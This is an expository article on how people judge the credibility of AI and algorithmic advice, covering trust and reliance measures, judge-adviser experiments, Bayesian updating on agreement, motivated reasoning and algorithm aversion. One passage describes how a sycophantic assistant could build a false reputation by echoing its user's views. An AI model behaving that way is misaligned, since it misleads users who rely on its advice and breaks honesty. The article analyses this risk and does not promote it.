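# How people judge the credibility of AI advice: accuracy records and preferred conclusions

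## Trust, reliance and how they are measured

People ask AI systems for forecasts and recommendations that they cannot easily check, so they have to judge how credible the answers are. Suppose a woman of 58 enters her savings, pension and monthly spending into an AI financial assistant and asks whether she can afford to retire at 62. The assistant replies that her money will probably last until she is 91. She does not know how often forecasts like this have come true, and it will be three decades before she finds out whether this one was right. She might hand in her notice, work one more year to be safe, or ignore the forecast. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how much such choices depend on the system's past accuracy and how much on what the user already expects or hopes.

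### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Much of the vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of that research, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The agent can be a person or a machine, and so can an adviser, which here means any source that gives a recommendation, answer or forecast to someone who makes the final decision. Trusting an adviser means being willing to depend on it even though its output may be wrong. Reliance is the act of following the advice or at least moving towards it.

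Lee and See described how trust leads to reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The woman with the pension forecast may believe it completely but keep working because she likes her job. People also rely on advisers they do not trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, describes students who used AI systems even though they complained that the systems invent facts and are terrible at mathematics. One student explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

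Accuracy is a property of the system and does not depend on how much people trust it. An adviser's accuracy record is how often, or how closely, its past answers matched what turned out to be true. People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, and how operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. They also distinguish calibration, which is the match between the level of trust and what the system can do, from resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts every assistant the same moderate amount may be about right on average but have no resolution.

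### The judge-adviser experiment

To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the user would have answered without the advice. Most use a judge-adviser experiment, in which a participant (the "judge") answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and answers again. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran a typical one in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph of a crowd and rated their confidence. They then saw a number that the researchers attributed either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, this number was always the true count. After a reminder of their first guess, participants estimated the number of people and rated their confidence again. They did this for ten photographs.

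The usual summary of such data is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the user moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice 140 and the final estimate 110, the participant has moved 10 of the 40 units toward the advice, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, 0.5 that they settled halfway between their first estimate and the advice, and 1 that they adopted the advice. Someone who goes from 100 down to 90 after seeing 140 has moved away from the advice and scores −0.25. Bogert and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, which would turn that score into +0.25, the same as if the participant had moved toward the advice. They also report a cut-off at −1, which is impossible with absolute values, so they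 may well have computed the signed version.

A low weight on advice can be appropriate, depending on how accurate the adviser is compared with the user. If their errors are unbiased, independent and of the same typical size, the best final estimate is halfway between their two estimates, so a weight of 0.25 is too small, but the same weight would be too large if the adviser were much less accurate. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, where their benchmark compares people's performance with the best achievable by combining the user's own prediction with the AI's. This comparison requires the experimenter to record the user's prediction before the AI's answer appears.

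Unless participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a researcher can report only how often the two ended up agreeing. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, that figure combines people who took the AI's answer with people who already had the same answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them asked for an answer before showing the advice. This design is somewhat artificial, because people may consult a chatbot before forming any view of their own.

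### When following advice is a mistake

Many decisions are a choice between two options, such as approving or rejecting a loan, rather than an estimate on a scale. For these decisions, the counterpart of weight of advice is switching, which happens when a user who first disagreed with the adviser adopts its answer. Switching improves the decision only if the adviser was right. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. A user's reliance is calibrated if they follow the adviser more when it is more likely to be right.

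A user answering yes-or-no questions might initially disagree with the AI on 100 of them, with the AI right on 80 and the user right on 20.

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User switches to the AI's answer | 72 | 16 (overreliance) |
| User keeps the first answer | 8 (underreliance) | 4 |
| Switching rate | 90% | 80% |

The user switched to the AI's answer in 88 cases out of 100, but that total doesn't show that the user hardly told right advice from wrong. The switching rate was 90% when the AI was right and 80% when it was wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two measures that separate these cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of the AI's right answers that the user switched to, here 72/80, or 0.90. Relative self-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user resisted, here 4/20, or 0.20.

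The user finishes with 72 + 4 = 76 right answers. Switching at random in 88% of cases would have produced about 73 (0.88 × 80 + 0.12 × 20), so the user's judgement about when to switch added about three right answers. Switching every time would have produced 80. Another user who also switches in 72 of the 80 cases but in only 4 of the 20 would have a lower overall switching rate, 76%, but get 88 questions right. The switching rates alone show which user followed the AI more, but not which used it better.

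Raees and Papangelis hold that accepting everything an accurate system recommends is not appropriate reliance, because the user is merely complying. That seems too strict when nothing in the individual case indicates that the system is wrong. A user who knows only that the AI is right in 80% of their disagreements does best to follow it every time, even though it will be wrong in the other 20%. Researchers count overreliance afterwards, using correct answers that the user didn't have and so had to judge what was likely.

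Studies also differ in how they count overreliance. Suppose that the user's first answer is wrong, the AI gives wrong advice, and the final answer is wrong too. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts this as overreliance, though the advice may have changed nothing. A newer scheme, used in ten of their 22 experiments, leaves such cases out and looks only at those where the user and the AI initially disagree, as the table above does. Overreliance rates from two papers may therefore have different denominators. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, so a researcher can observe reliance on advice about them but cannot classify it as good or bad.

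### Expected answers and hoped-for answers

These counts do not show why a user switched or refused to. A user may have switched because the advice was belief-consistent, meaning it matched what they already thought was true, or because it supported a preferred conclusion, meaning one they wanted to be true. The two reasons look much the same from outside, but they are distinct because a user may dislike what they believe or want something to be true without expecting it.

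Prior belief and hope can be distinguished when a person expects one result and wants another. Suppose a patient who has been losing weight for months and has a family history of bowel cancer expects a scan to show a tumour but hopes it will be clear. If she would find an AI system's report of a probable tumour more convincing than a report of nothing abnormal, her prior belief is the more likely explanation. If she would find the clear result more convincing, hope is more likely. Most everyday cases are harder to interpret because people expect the result they want. An investor who bought a share because she expects it to rise also wants it to rise, so either belief or hope could explain her trust in an AI forecast of a rise.

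Whether a user is being unreasonable depends partly on whether they believe a conclusion or merely want it to be true. Bayes's rule implies that agreement with a well-founded belief can be real evidence that an adviser is reliable, but wanting something to be true is not evidence of anything. Experimenters can separate the two by asking participants both what they think will happen and what they would like to happen. A better method is to create the wish at random, for instance by promising half the participants a bonus if a price goes up and the other half a bonus if it goes down.

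The standard measures of reliance also cannot capture the effect of belief-consistent advice when it fully matches the user's first answer. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator in the weight of advice is zero, and Bogert and colleagues follow the usual practice of dropping those observations. Switching can likewise be measured only when the adviser and user initially disagree. To study full agreement, researchers have to use ratings, changes in confidence, or what people will pay.

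### What each measure captures

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants planned a course schedule with a human adviser, in some conditions with an AI checker as well. They then rated the adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence, gave a trust score out of 100, and marked on a seven-point scale how likely they were to use the adviser again. Every final schedule was correct, but participants who had seen the adviser overlook an invalid course gave lower ratings, so the ratings reflected the process as well as the result. The question about future use comes closest to measuring reliance, but in Lee and See's chain it measures an intention, which people may not act on.

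Switching and weight of advice measure behaviour, which also depends on how little the user knows. A participant who is guessing may change answers by chance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, correct for this on two-option questions. If a participant's confidence in the first answer is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, they put the probability of a chance switch at (1 − c)/2, which is zero for someone who is certain and one half for someone with no idea. They also measure how far confidence moves towards the adviser's answer, which detects persuasion too weak to cause a switch.

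Willingness to pay measures what the advice is worth to the user. In a common version, the experimenter asks for the most a participant would pay to see the adviser's answer, then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the offer, the participant pays the price and sees the advice. Participants gain nothing by understating their offer, because it determines only whether they buy the advice, not what it costs. If a right answer earns $10, and a participant thinks she has a 60% chance of being right alone and an 80% chance if she follows the adviser, the advice is worth $2 to her. If she were already 95% sure of her own answer, the same adviser would not change her mind, so the advice would be worth nothing to her even if she thought highly of it. A high offer is also ambiguous, since some people may be paying for reassurance.

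In an incentivised choice, participants earn more for a correct answer, so backing an adviser out of politeness or because its answer is pleasant can earn them less. Bogert and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for taking part and gave the most accurate fifth another 50 cents each. That is a weak incentive, because someone of average accuracy gains nothing from a slightly better estimate. When the answer is a probability, the payment formula needs care. Under proper scoring rules, participants expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe.

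These measures pick up different things, and studies find that ratings and behaviour agree only loosely. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between trust in the system and following its recommendation, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation in agreement unexplained. The kind of trust may matter. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance, but this is weak evidence because the p-value was 0.04 and several dimensions of trust were tested.

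An intervention can also change one measure without changing the other. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to hard medical questions. Shading the individual words the model was least certain of raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but trust ratings did not differ significantly. Participants did not give their own answers before seeing the AI's, so some who agreed may have given the same answer without it, though probably few had firm views on such questions.

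The widest gap between stated trust and behaviour is in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues. Students discussed four questions with an AI assistant and learned the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer all four times. On a fifth question, where the assistant always disagreed with them, these students still adopted its answer in 61% of cases. That figure would have been hard to predict from their later ratings, which put their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7. Part of the gap arises because the fifth question was one on which the student had been especially unsure, and the chance correction alone predicts switching of about 40% there. The ratings did rank the assistants in the same order as the behaviour did. Students gave an assistant that had always been right a rating of 4.1 and adopted its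 answer in 95% of cases, compared with 3.9 and 80% for one that had been right half the time.

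## When agreement is good evidence that an adviser is reliable

People who do not know an adviser's accuracy record can still compare its answer with what they already think. Suppose the woman who hopes to retire at 62 has worked out that her savings should last until she is about 90. She will probably think better of the assistant if it answers 91 than if it answers 74. If she has good grounds for her figure, a careful statistician would do the same, even though it looks like a bias towards her own opinion.

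### How agreement raises credibility

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) bases a theory of the news business on this inference. Readers cannot directly observe which newspapers are accurate. But an accurate newspaper reports the truth more often than an inaccurate one, so a reader who thinks something is probably true should expect an accurate newspaper to report it. If a newspaper reports the opposite, either she or the newspaper is wrong, so it is reasonable for her to trust the newspaper somewhat less.

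The size of this effect is easy to work out for a yes-or-no question. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be good, meaning that it is right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning that it is right 50% of the time. The user is 80% sure that the answer is yes, and the adviser reaches its answer without knowing hers. A good adviser agrees with her when both of them are right and when both are wrong:

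P(agree | good) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A useless adviser agrees half the time whatever she thinks. Bayes's rule then gives the adviser's credibility, which here means the probability that it is good:

P(good | agree) = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60

P(good | disagree) = 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 0.34

A single agreement should raise the adviser's credibility from 50% to about 60%, and a single disagreement should lower it to about 34%. The effect depends on how sure the user is.

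| User's confidence in her answer | Chance that a good adviser agrees | Credibility after agreement | Credibility after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 62% | 55% | 43% |
| 80% | 74% | 60% | 34% |
| 95% | 86% | 63% | 22% |

A user who has no idea of the answer learns nothing about an adviser when it agrees with her guess, because good and useless advisers are equally likely to agree. When a user is confident in her answer, disagreement changes her view of the adviser's credibility more than agreement does, because she expected it to agree.

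Two people can therefore hear the same advice, reason correctly from what they already believed, and come to trust the adviser differently. If the first is 80% sure the answer is yes and the second is 80% sure it is no, a yes from the adviser raises the adviser's credibility to 60% for the first person and lowers it to 34% for the second.

The advice should also change what the user thinks about the question. Before she hears the advice, the adviser has a 70% chance of being right, the average of 90% and 50%. If the adviser agrees with her, her confidence in yes should rise from 80% to about 90%, and if it disagrees, her confidence should fall to about 63%. A user who responds to disagreement only by trusting the adviser less, and stays just as sure of her answer, is not following Bayes's rule.

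### When agreement misleads

The calculation assumes that the user is right as often as she thinks she is. Suppose instead that she is overconfident, and feels 80% sure of each answer but is right only half the time. A good adviser now agrees with her on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of questions. She expects a good adviser to agree on 74% of them and a useless one on 50%, so she mistakes the good adviser for a useless one. If it agrees on five of the first ten questions, she should, given her beliefs, put its credibility at about 21%. After ten agreements in twenty, she should put it at about 7%, so more experience makes her more certain of the wrong conclusion.

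Milder overconfidence can have the same effect more slowly. If she feels 80% sure but is right less than about 66% of the time, a good adviser will lose credibility with her in the long run. If she is right 80% of the time, as she thinks, she will usually come to recognise a good adviser. If it agrees with her on 15 of 20 questions, she should put its credibility at about 93%.

An adviser that knows nothing can also gain credibility by repeating what the user already thinks. Each agreement multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.74/0.50, or 1.48. Five agreements in a row multiply them by about 7.1, which raises its credibility from 50% to about 88%, and ten raise it to about 98%. A sycophantic assistant, which agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy, could build a reputation this way. Being well calibrated does not protect the user, because she never sees the disagreements that would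 lower the adviser's credibility.

Someone who judges an adviser by how often it agrees with her can allow for the possibility that it merely repeats her answers. Suppose she starts with a 45% chance that the adviser is good, 45% that it is useless and 10% that it repeats her answers. A good adviser should disagree with her about one time in four, so unbroken agreement is a reason for suspicion. After five agreements in a row, the adviser is about equally likely to be good or to be repeating her answers, at 47% each. After ten, the chance that it is repeating them is about 82%.

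Agreement can be weak evidence of reliability even when the adviser isn't deliberately echoing the user. If the user formed her view from a popular article and an AI system learned the same claim from it, they will agree whether or not the article is right. The calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent, which is false when they share a source.

Users avoid most of these errors if they get outcome feedback, meaning they learn the true answer after deciding, because they can then score the adviser against the truth instead of their own opinion. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 0.9/0.5, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.5. Suppose an echoing adviser repeats five answers from the user who is right half the time, and three of them turn out to be right. The adviser's credibility should then be about 19%, compared with 88% if she never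 learned the true answers.

Gentzkow and Shapiro apply the same reasoning to the media. In their model, newspapers slant their reports towards what customers already believe to look accurate, even though this can leave everyone, including the newspapers, worse off. They predict less slant when customers receive independent evidence about what happened, and argue that competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce it.

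Whether users are entitled to judge advice by their own beliefs is partly a philosophical question. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of psychological research, describes two standards. The first lets people expect more flaws in evidence against their outlooks, because those outlooks rest on experience and argument. The second requires people to judge a piece of evidence the same way whichever side it supports. One problem with the first standard is that people partly choose which sources to trust, so a belief may result from earlier one-sided trust. The worked example supports the first standard only for beliefs that are about as accurate as the user thinks they are, and few people know whether theirs are.

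### Why wanting an answer to be true is different

These formulas do not depend on which answer the user would like. The chance that a good adviser gives a particular answer depends on the truth, which the user's wishes do not usually affect. The exception is an adviser that tailors its answers to please her, whose welcome news she should find less convincing. Her wishes can reasonably affect what she does next. A patient whose scan suggests a tumour has good reason to ask for another test before surgery, but she can do that without thinking the first scan any less accurate.

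Psychologists have long argued that wishes affect belief through motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence so as to reach a preferred conclusion. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), an influential review, distinguishes the goal of being accurate from "directional" goals of reaching a particular conclusion. People with an accuracy goal reason in whichever ways they think are best, while people with a directional goal search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want. For example, a student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures, without noticing that her search was one-sided.

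Kunda thought that plausibility limits this process because people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the unwelcome conclusion when they cannot. In an experiment by Sherman and Kunda, half the participants read about a study showing that caffeine worsened a serious disease, and half read that it slowed the disease. People whose own caffeine habits made the result unwelcome listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated them as less sound. They still recognised that some parts of the study were stronger than others. If Kunda is right, a user who dislikes a forecast will discount it most when they can point to a weakness in it.

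Much of this evidence can be explained by people's prior beliefs rather than their wishes. Kunda acknowledged that critics in the 1970s had argued that prior beliefs could account for every study of motivated reasoning then available. For example, smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking, but they may have thought smoking less dangerous before they read it. Similarly, people who fail a test of intelligence or social skill tend to doubt that the test is valid, and those with good evidence of their own ability may be right to doubt it.

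In a study by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Participants criticised the methods of whichever study contradicted them, and their views ended up further apart. Suppose that the user from the worked example, who is 80% sure that the answer is yes, hears yes from one adviser and no from another, and knows nothing else about either. By Bayes's rule, she should put the credibility of the agreeing adviser at about 55% and that of the other at about 26%. The two answers cancel out, so she should still be 80% sure. Participants could therefore reasonably trust one study more than the other, but in this simple model they should not become more certain after reading balanced evidence.

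Even that extra certainty need not come from wanting the belief to be true, since people may count their prior belief twice, once when they dismiss the study that contradicts it and again when they draw their conclusion. Kunda also pointed out that the experimenters had supplied the criticisms. After reading a single study and before seeing any criticisms of it, participants on both sides had moved towards its conclusion.

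In a 1987 study, Kunda tried to rule out prior belief as the explanation. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but men showed no such difference. If heavy coffee drinkers in general believed caffeine was safe, the men should have shown the same pattern. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the risks as mild. This is better evidence than the smoking study that readers doubted the claim because they wished it were false, but it is not conclusive, because a woman who has drunk coffee for years without harm has some personal evidence about its effect on women that a man lacks.

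### Unwelcome test results

Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Participants who thought an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result.

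Ditto and Lopez concluded that people demand more evidence for conclusions they don't want. But most people also believe they are healthy. Participants who thought the strip would turn green if they were healthy therefore expected it to change and had a reason to wait longer. The others expected no change, so they had no reason to wait.

When the test is real, checking a bad result more than a good one can make sense for the same reason. Suppose a person thinks she has a 10% chance of being ill and takes a test that is right 90% of the time. A bad result raises the chance of illness to 50%, and a good result lowers it to about 1%. She would learn much more from a repeat test after the bad result, even if she had no preference about the answer.

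Ditto and Lopez had decided at random what green would mean, and random assignment usually lets researchers attribute a difference to the thing they varied. But the unwelcome result was also the unexpected one, so they had varied two things together. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make the same objection to two common designs in political psychology. In "outcome switching", participants read identical descriptions of a study's methods, but its conclusion suits their politics in one version and not in the other. In "party cues", participants read identical information endorsed by either their own side or the other. The change of conclusion or endorser is supposed to affect participants only through their political motives, but it also changes how well the information fits what they already believe, or how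 reliable they think its source is. Tappin and colleagues claim only that these designs cannot separate motivated reasoning from the alternatives, not that it is absent.

### An experiment that cancels out prior belief

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment that removed prior belief from the comparison. Participants answered numerical questions, such as what the US murder and manslaughter rate was in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, given that it was 54 per million people in 2008. They gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs. Answering honestly earned them the most money on average.

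Each participant then saw a message stating either that the answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. A computer had randomly picked the source of the message, either True News, which always sent the correct message, or Fake News, which always sent the incorrect one. Participants didn't know which source had been picked, and stated the probability that it was True News in steps of one tenth. A participant who stated a probability of a earned 100 × (1 − (1 − a)²) points if the source was True News and 100 × (1 − a²) if it was Fake News. This is a proper scoring rule, so honest answers earned the most points on average, and more points meant a better chance of a $10 bonus.

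The message carries no information about its source. The participant has just said that the truth is equally likely to lie above or below her guess, so by her own account True News and Fake News each had a one-half chance of sending "greater than". The two probabilities cancel in Bayes's rule, and her belief in the source's credibility should not change. Thaler thus puts every participant in the row of the worked example's table where the user is 50% confident and learns nothing from agreement.

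The message has to compare the answer with the participant's own median guess so that her belief does not favour either "greater than" or "less than". Suppose that the message had instead compared the answer with the 2008 rate of 54, and that a Republican was 70% sure that murders had increased under Obama. If the two sources were equally likely, she should give "greater than 54" a 70% chance of coming from True News, and a researcher could not tell whether she was expressing a belief or a wish. If she still trusts "greater than" more when the message refers to her own median, something other than her belief about the murder rate must explain it.

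Thaler used nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and crime by refugees, and assumed that people wanted the answers that suited their party. In the main experiment, 987 participants passed the attention checks. On average, those who preferred one party to the other rated messages that favoured it as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it (standard error 0.6). The difference was significant on eight of the nine topics and larger for stronger partisans. Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. After adjusting for differences between participants, he found that they rated favourable political messages about 4 points higher than neutral ones, and unfavourable messages about 5 points lower.

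Participants also gave Fake News about 6 points more credibility than True News on political topics, but not on neutral ones. People who want a high answer tend to guess too high, so the correct message is that the answer is lower, which they don't want to hear. Thaler repeated the study a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

Thaler let half of the participants revise their guesses, and they followed favourable messages more than unfavourable ones. This suggests that participants believed their own ratings and were not just giving up a few points to support their party. Someone who only wanted to express loyalty could have done so in the first guess and would have had no reason to move further in the same direction.

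Errors in the first guess are harder to dismiss. A participant with no preferred answer would produce the 9-point gap if she really thought there was a 54.5% chance, instead of 50%, that the truth lay on her party's side of her stated guess. Small errors could therefore explain the gap if they leaned consistently away from the party's position. This could happen if people thought a little more about the question on the second screen and moved closer to their party's view. Thaler found no sign that participants spent longer on favourable messages (14.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.8 for unfavourable ones), which counts against one-sided deliberation but doesn't rule it out. The larger effect among strong partisans and the gains and losses relative to neutral topics fit motivated reasoning well, but they would also fit errors that grow with partisanship.

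### Pleasant news and assigned wishes

A conclusion can be pleasant without having this effect. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020), a companion paper, used the same method with questions about matters such as infant mortality, global poverty and how many children survive leukaemia. Its more than 1,500 participants rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7. The method did detect motivated reasoning elsewhere in the same research, where participants gave 5.3 points more credibility to messages that suited their party and 8.5 points more to messages saying they had done better on the questions than they expected. The good-news estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the political one.

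People responded about equally to good and bad news whether their first guesses were hopeful or gloomy. This suggests that the average of roughly zero did not come from optimists who favoured good news and pessimists who favoured bad news cancelling each other out. In a separate survey, most people expected good news to make others happier but did not expect it to distort anyone's judgement. Thaler concludes that happiness alone does not produce motivated reasoning, and that people need some further stake, such as their identity or self-image. The good news in his study was about other people, so the result may not hold for a forecast about the user's own health or savings.

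Other researchers have separated the effects of wishes and beliefs by giving participants a preference. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues led participants to favour one contestant before showing them most of a close basketball game or endurance race. If researchers choose at random whom each person will favour, the groups favouring each contestant should start with the same beliefs on average, so a difference in their forecasts must come from the preference.

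Participants backed their favourite more often when asked who would win than when asked who was more likely to win, even though both questions offered the same two options. Park and colleagues suggest that people take a request for a prediction as an invitation to follow a hunch. Earlier experiments that assigned participants an outcome to wish for found clear bias in predictions but often no significant bias in probability estimates. A person who predicts the outcome she wants may therefore know that it is unlikely.

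When researchers cannot assign people a conclusion to prefer, they can ask about their preferences and beliefs separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024) in which participants reported whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, and only some of them knew its results. Both beliefs and preferences contributed to biased judgements. Asking about the two separately does not fully separate them, because people may believe that a policy works partly because they want it to.

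To show that people trust AI advice because they like its conclusion, an experiment needs to measure their prior beliefs, or hold them fixed, while varying how desirable the conclusion is. Investors who chose their own shares probably already expected the price to rise, so their extra trust in an AI that forecasts a rise could reflect that expectation rather than wishful thinking. The same result among people who received their shares by lottery would be much better evidence of wishful thinking.

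## How people treat advice from a machine compared with advice from a person

The worked examples so far gave every adviser a starting credibility of 50%, but real users start from their general views of machines and people, and they often expect more of a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) includes a study in which people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Those who had not yet seen any forecasts thought they would rank 17 of the 50 states exactly right and that a statistical model would get 30. The true figures were about 2 for people and 6 for the model. People were right to rate the model above themselves, but they expected so much of it that its actual results were likely to disappoint them.

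### Choosing after seeing mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people keep using an algorithm (any formula or rule that turns data into a forecast) after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how successful the student had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts.

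The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

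Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who hadn't. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

The size of this effect varied. Dietvorst and colleagues compared participants who saw both sets of results with those who never saw the model's. In the first study, the reported tests work out to a correlation of 0.38 between seeing the results and rejecting the model. The correlation was 0.23 when participants chose between the model and another participant, and only 0.12 and 0.15 in two online studies that used the airline task. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's in the airline task, but only 15–29% larger in the student task. Participants may therefore have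 been more forgiving when the model's advantage was easier to see, though the tasks also differed in who took part and how much they could earn.

Losing confidence in an algorithm after one error can be reasonable. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an algorithm works properly and is right 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is faulty and right half the time. She should expect it to be right 86% of the time. After one error, that falls to 63%, because a faulty algorithm makes errors ten times as often. If she is already sure that a human forecaster is right between 65% and 75% of the time, one human error should hardly change her estimate, so she should now prefer the person. But if the algorithm gets 18 of its first 20 answers right, she should be almost certain that it works properly and prefer it again.

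Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model make smaller errors on average. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even those who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its results. In the first study, participants who saw both sets of results estimated on average that the model would come within five percentiles of the correct answer 37% of the time, and that they would do so 32% of the time. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Low estimates of the model's accuracy therefore do not fully explain why people rejected it.

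Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. If so, a person's past errors matter less than the model's. But this could not justify their choice in the first study, because nobody received feedback to learn from during the ten forecasts that counted.

### The same advice under two labels

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) examined how people treat an algorithm whose past results they have not seen. Most of the experiments used the judge-adviser design and gave everyone the same advice, but the researchers attributed it either to an algorithm or to people. In the first three tasks below, the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, so both descriptions were true.

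| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight on algorithm's advice | Weight on human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A visual estimate, with advice from one person or from an algorithm using 314 people's estimates | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

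For the photograph and dating tasks, the average weights participants gave to human and algorithmic advice differed by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment. The researchers expected participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave it about 0.11 less.

Participants still gave the algorithm too little weight. In the last experiment in the table, they followed the algorithm more than they followed a person, but fell further short of the best use of its advice. People who heard one other person's guess should have moved about halfway towards it, but moved 0.24 of the way. Those who received the algorithm's advice, an average of 314 guesses, should have almost abandoned their own guess, but moved only 0.34 of the way.

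Expertise made people less willing to take advice from either source. Logg and colleagues asked 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, while the professionals heavily discounted both. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The evidence about accuracy is weak because it covers only three forecasts, and on one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to something that happened.

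### Why the two results are compatible

Whether people have seen the algorithm's errors explains much of the difference. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, and 88% of participants chose to base their bonus on the algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in its forecasts than in human ones.

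Whether people choose an algorithm's advice also depends on the alternative. In the same experiment by Logg and colleagues, only 66% of participants chose the algorithm over their own estimate. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same whether the alternative was their own estimate or a fellow participant's, but participants were more confident in themselves than in a fellow participant. Part of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence, which would also lead people to neglect good human advice.

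The two designs also gave participants different options. Someone choosing between her own forecasts and a model's must give up one set completely, whereas someone who receives advice can adjust her forecast partway toward it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly.

In the last of Bogert and colleagues' three experiments on counting people in photographs, half the advice was correct and half was double the true number. Participants gave more weight overall to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a crowd of 5,000 people. But bad advice lowered the weight participants gave the algorithm by about 0.14, compared with 0.11 for the crowd, a small difference that was only just significant (p = 0.043). In all three experiments, the algorithm's advantage in weight was nearly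 0.04 larger on difficult photographs than on easy ones.

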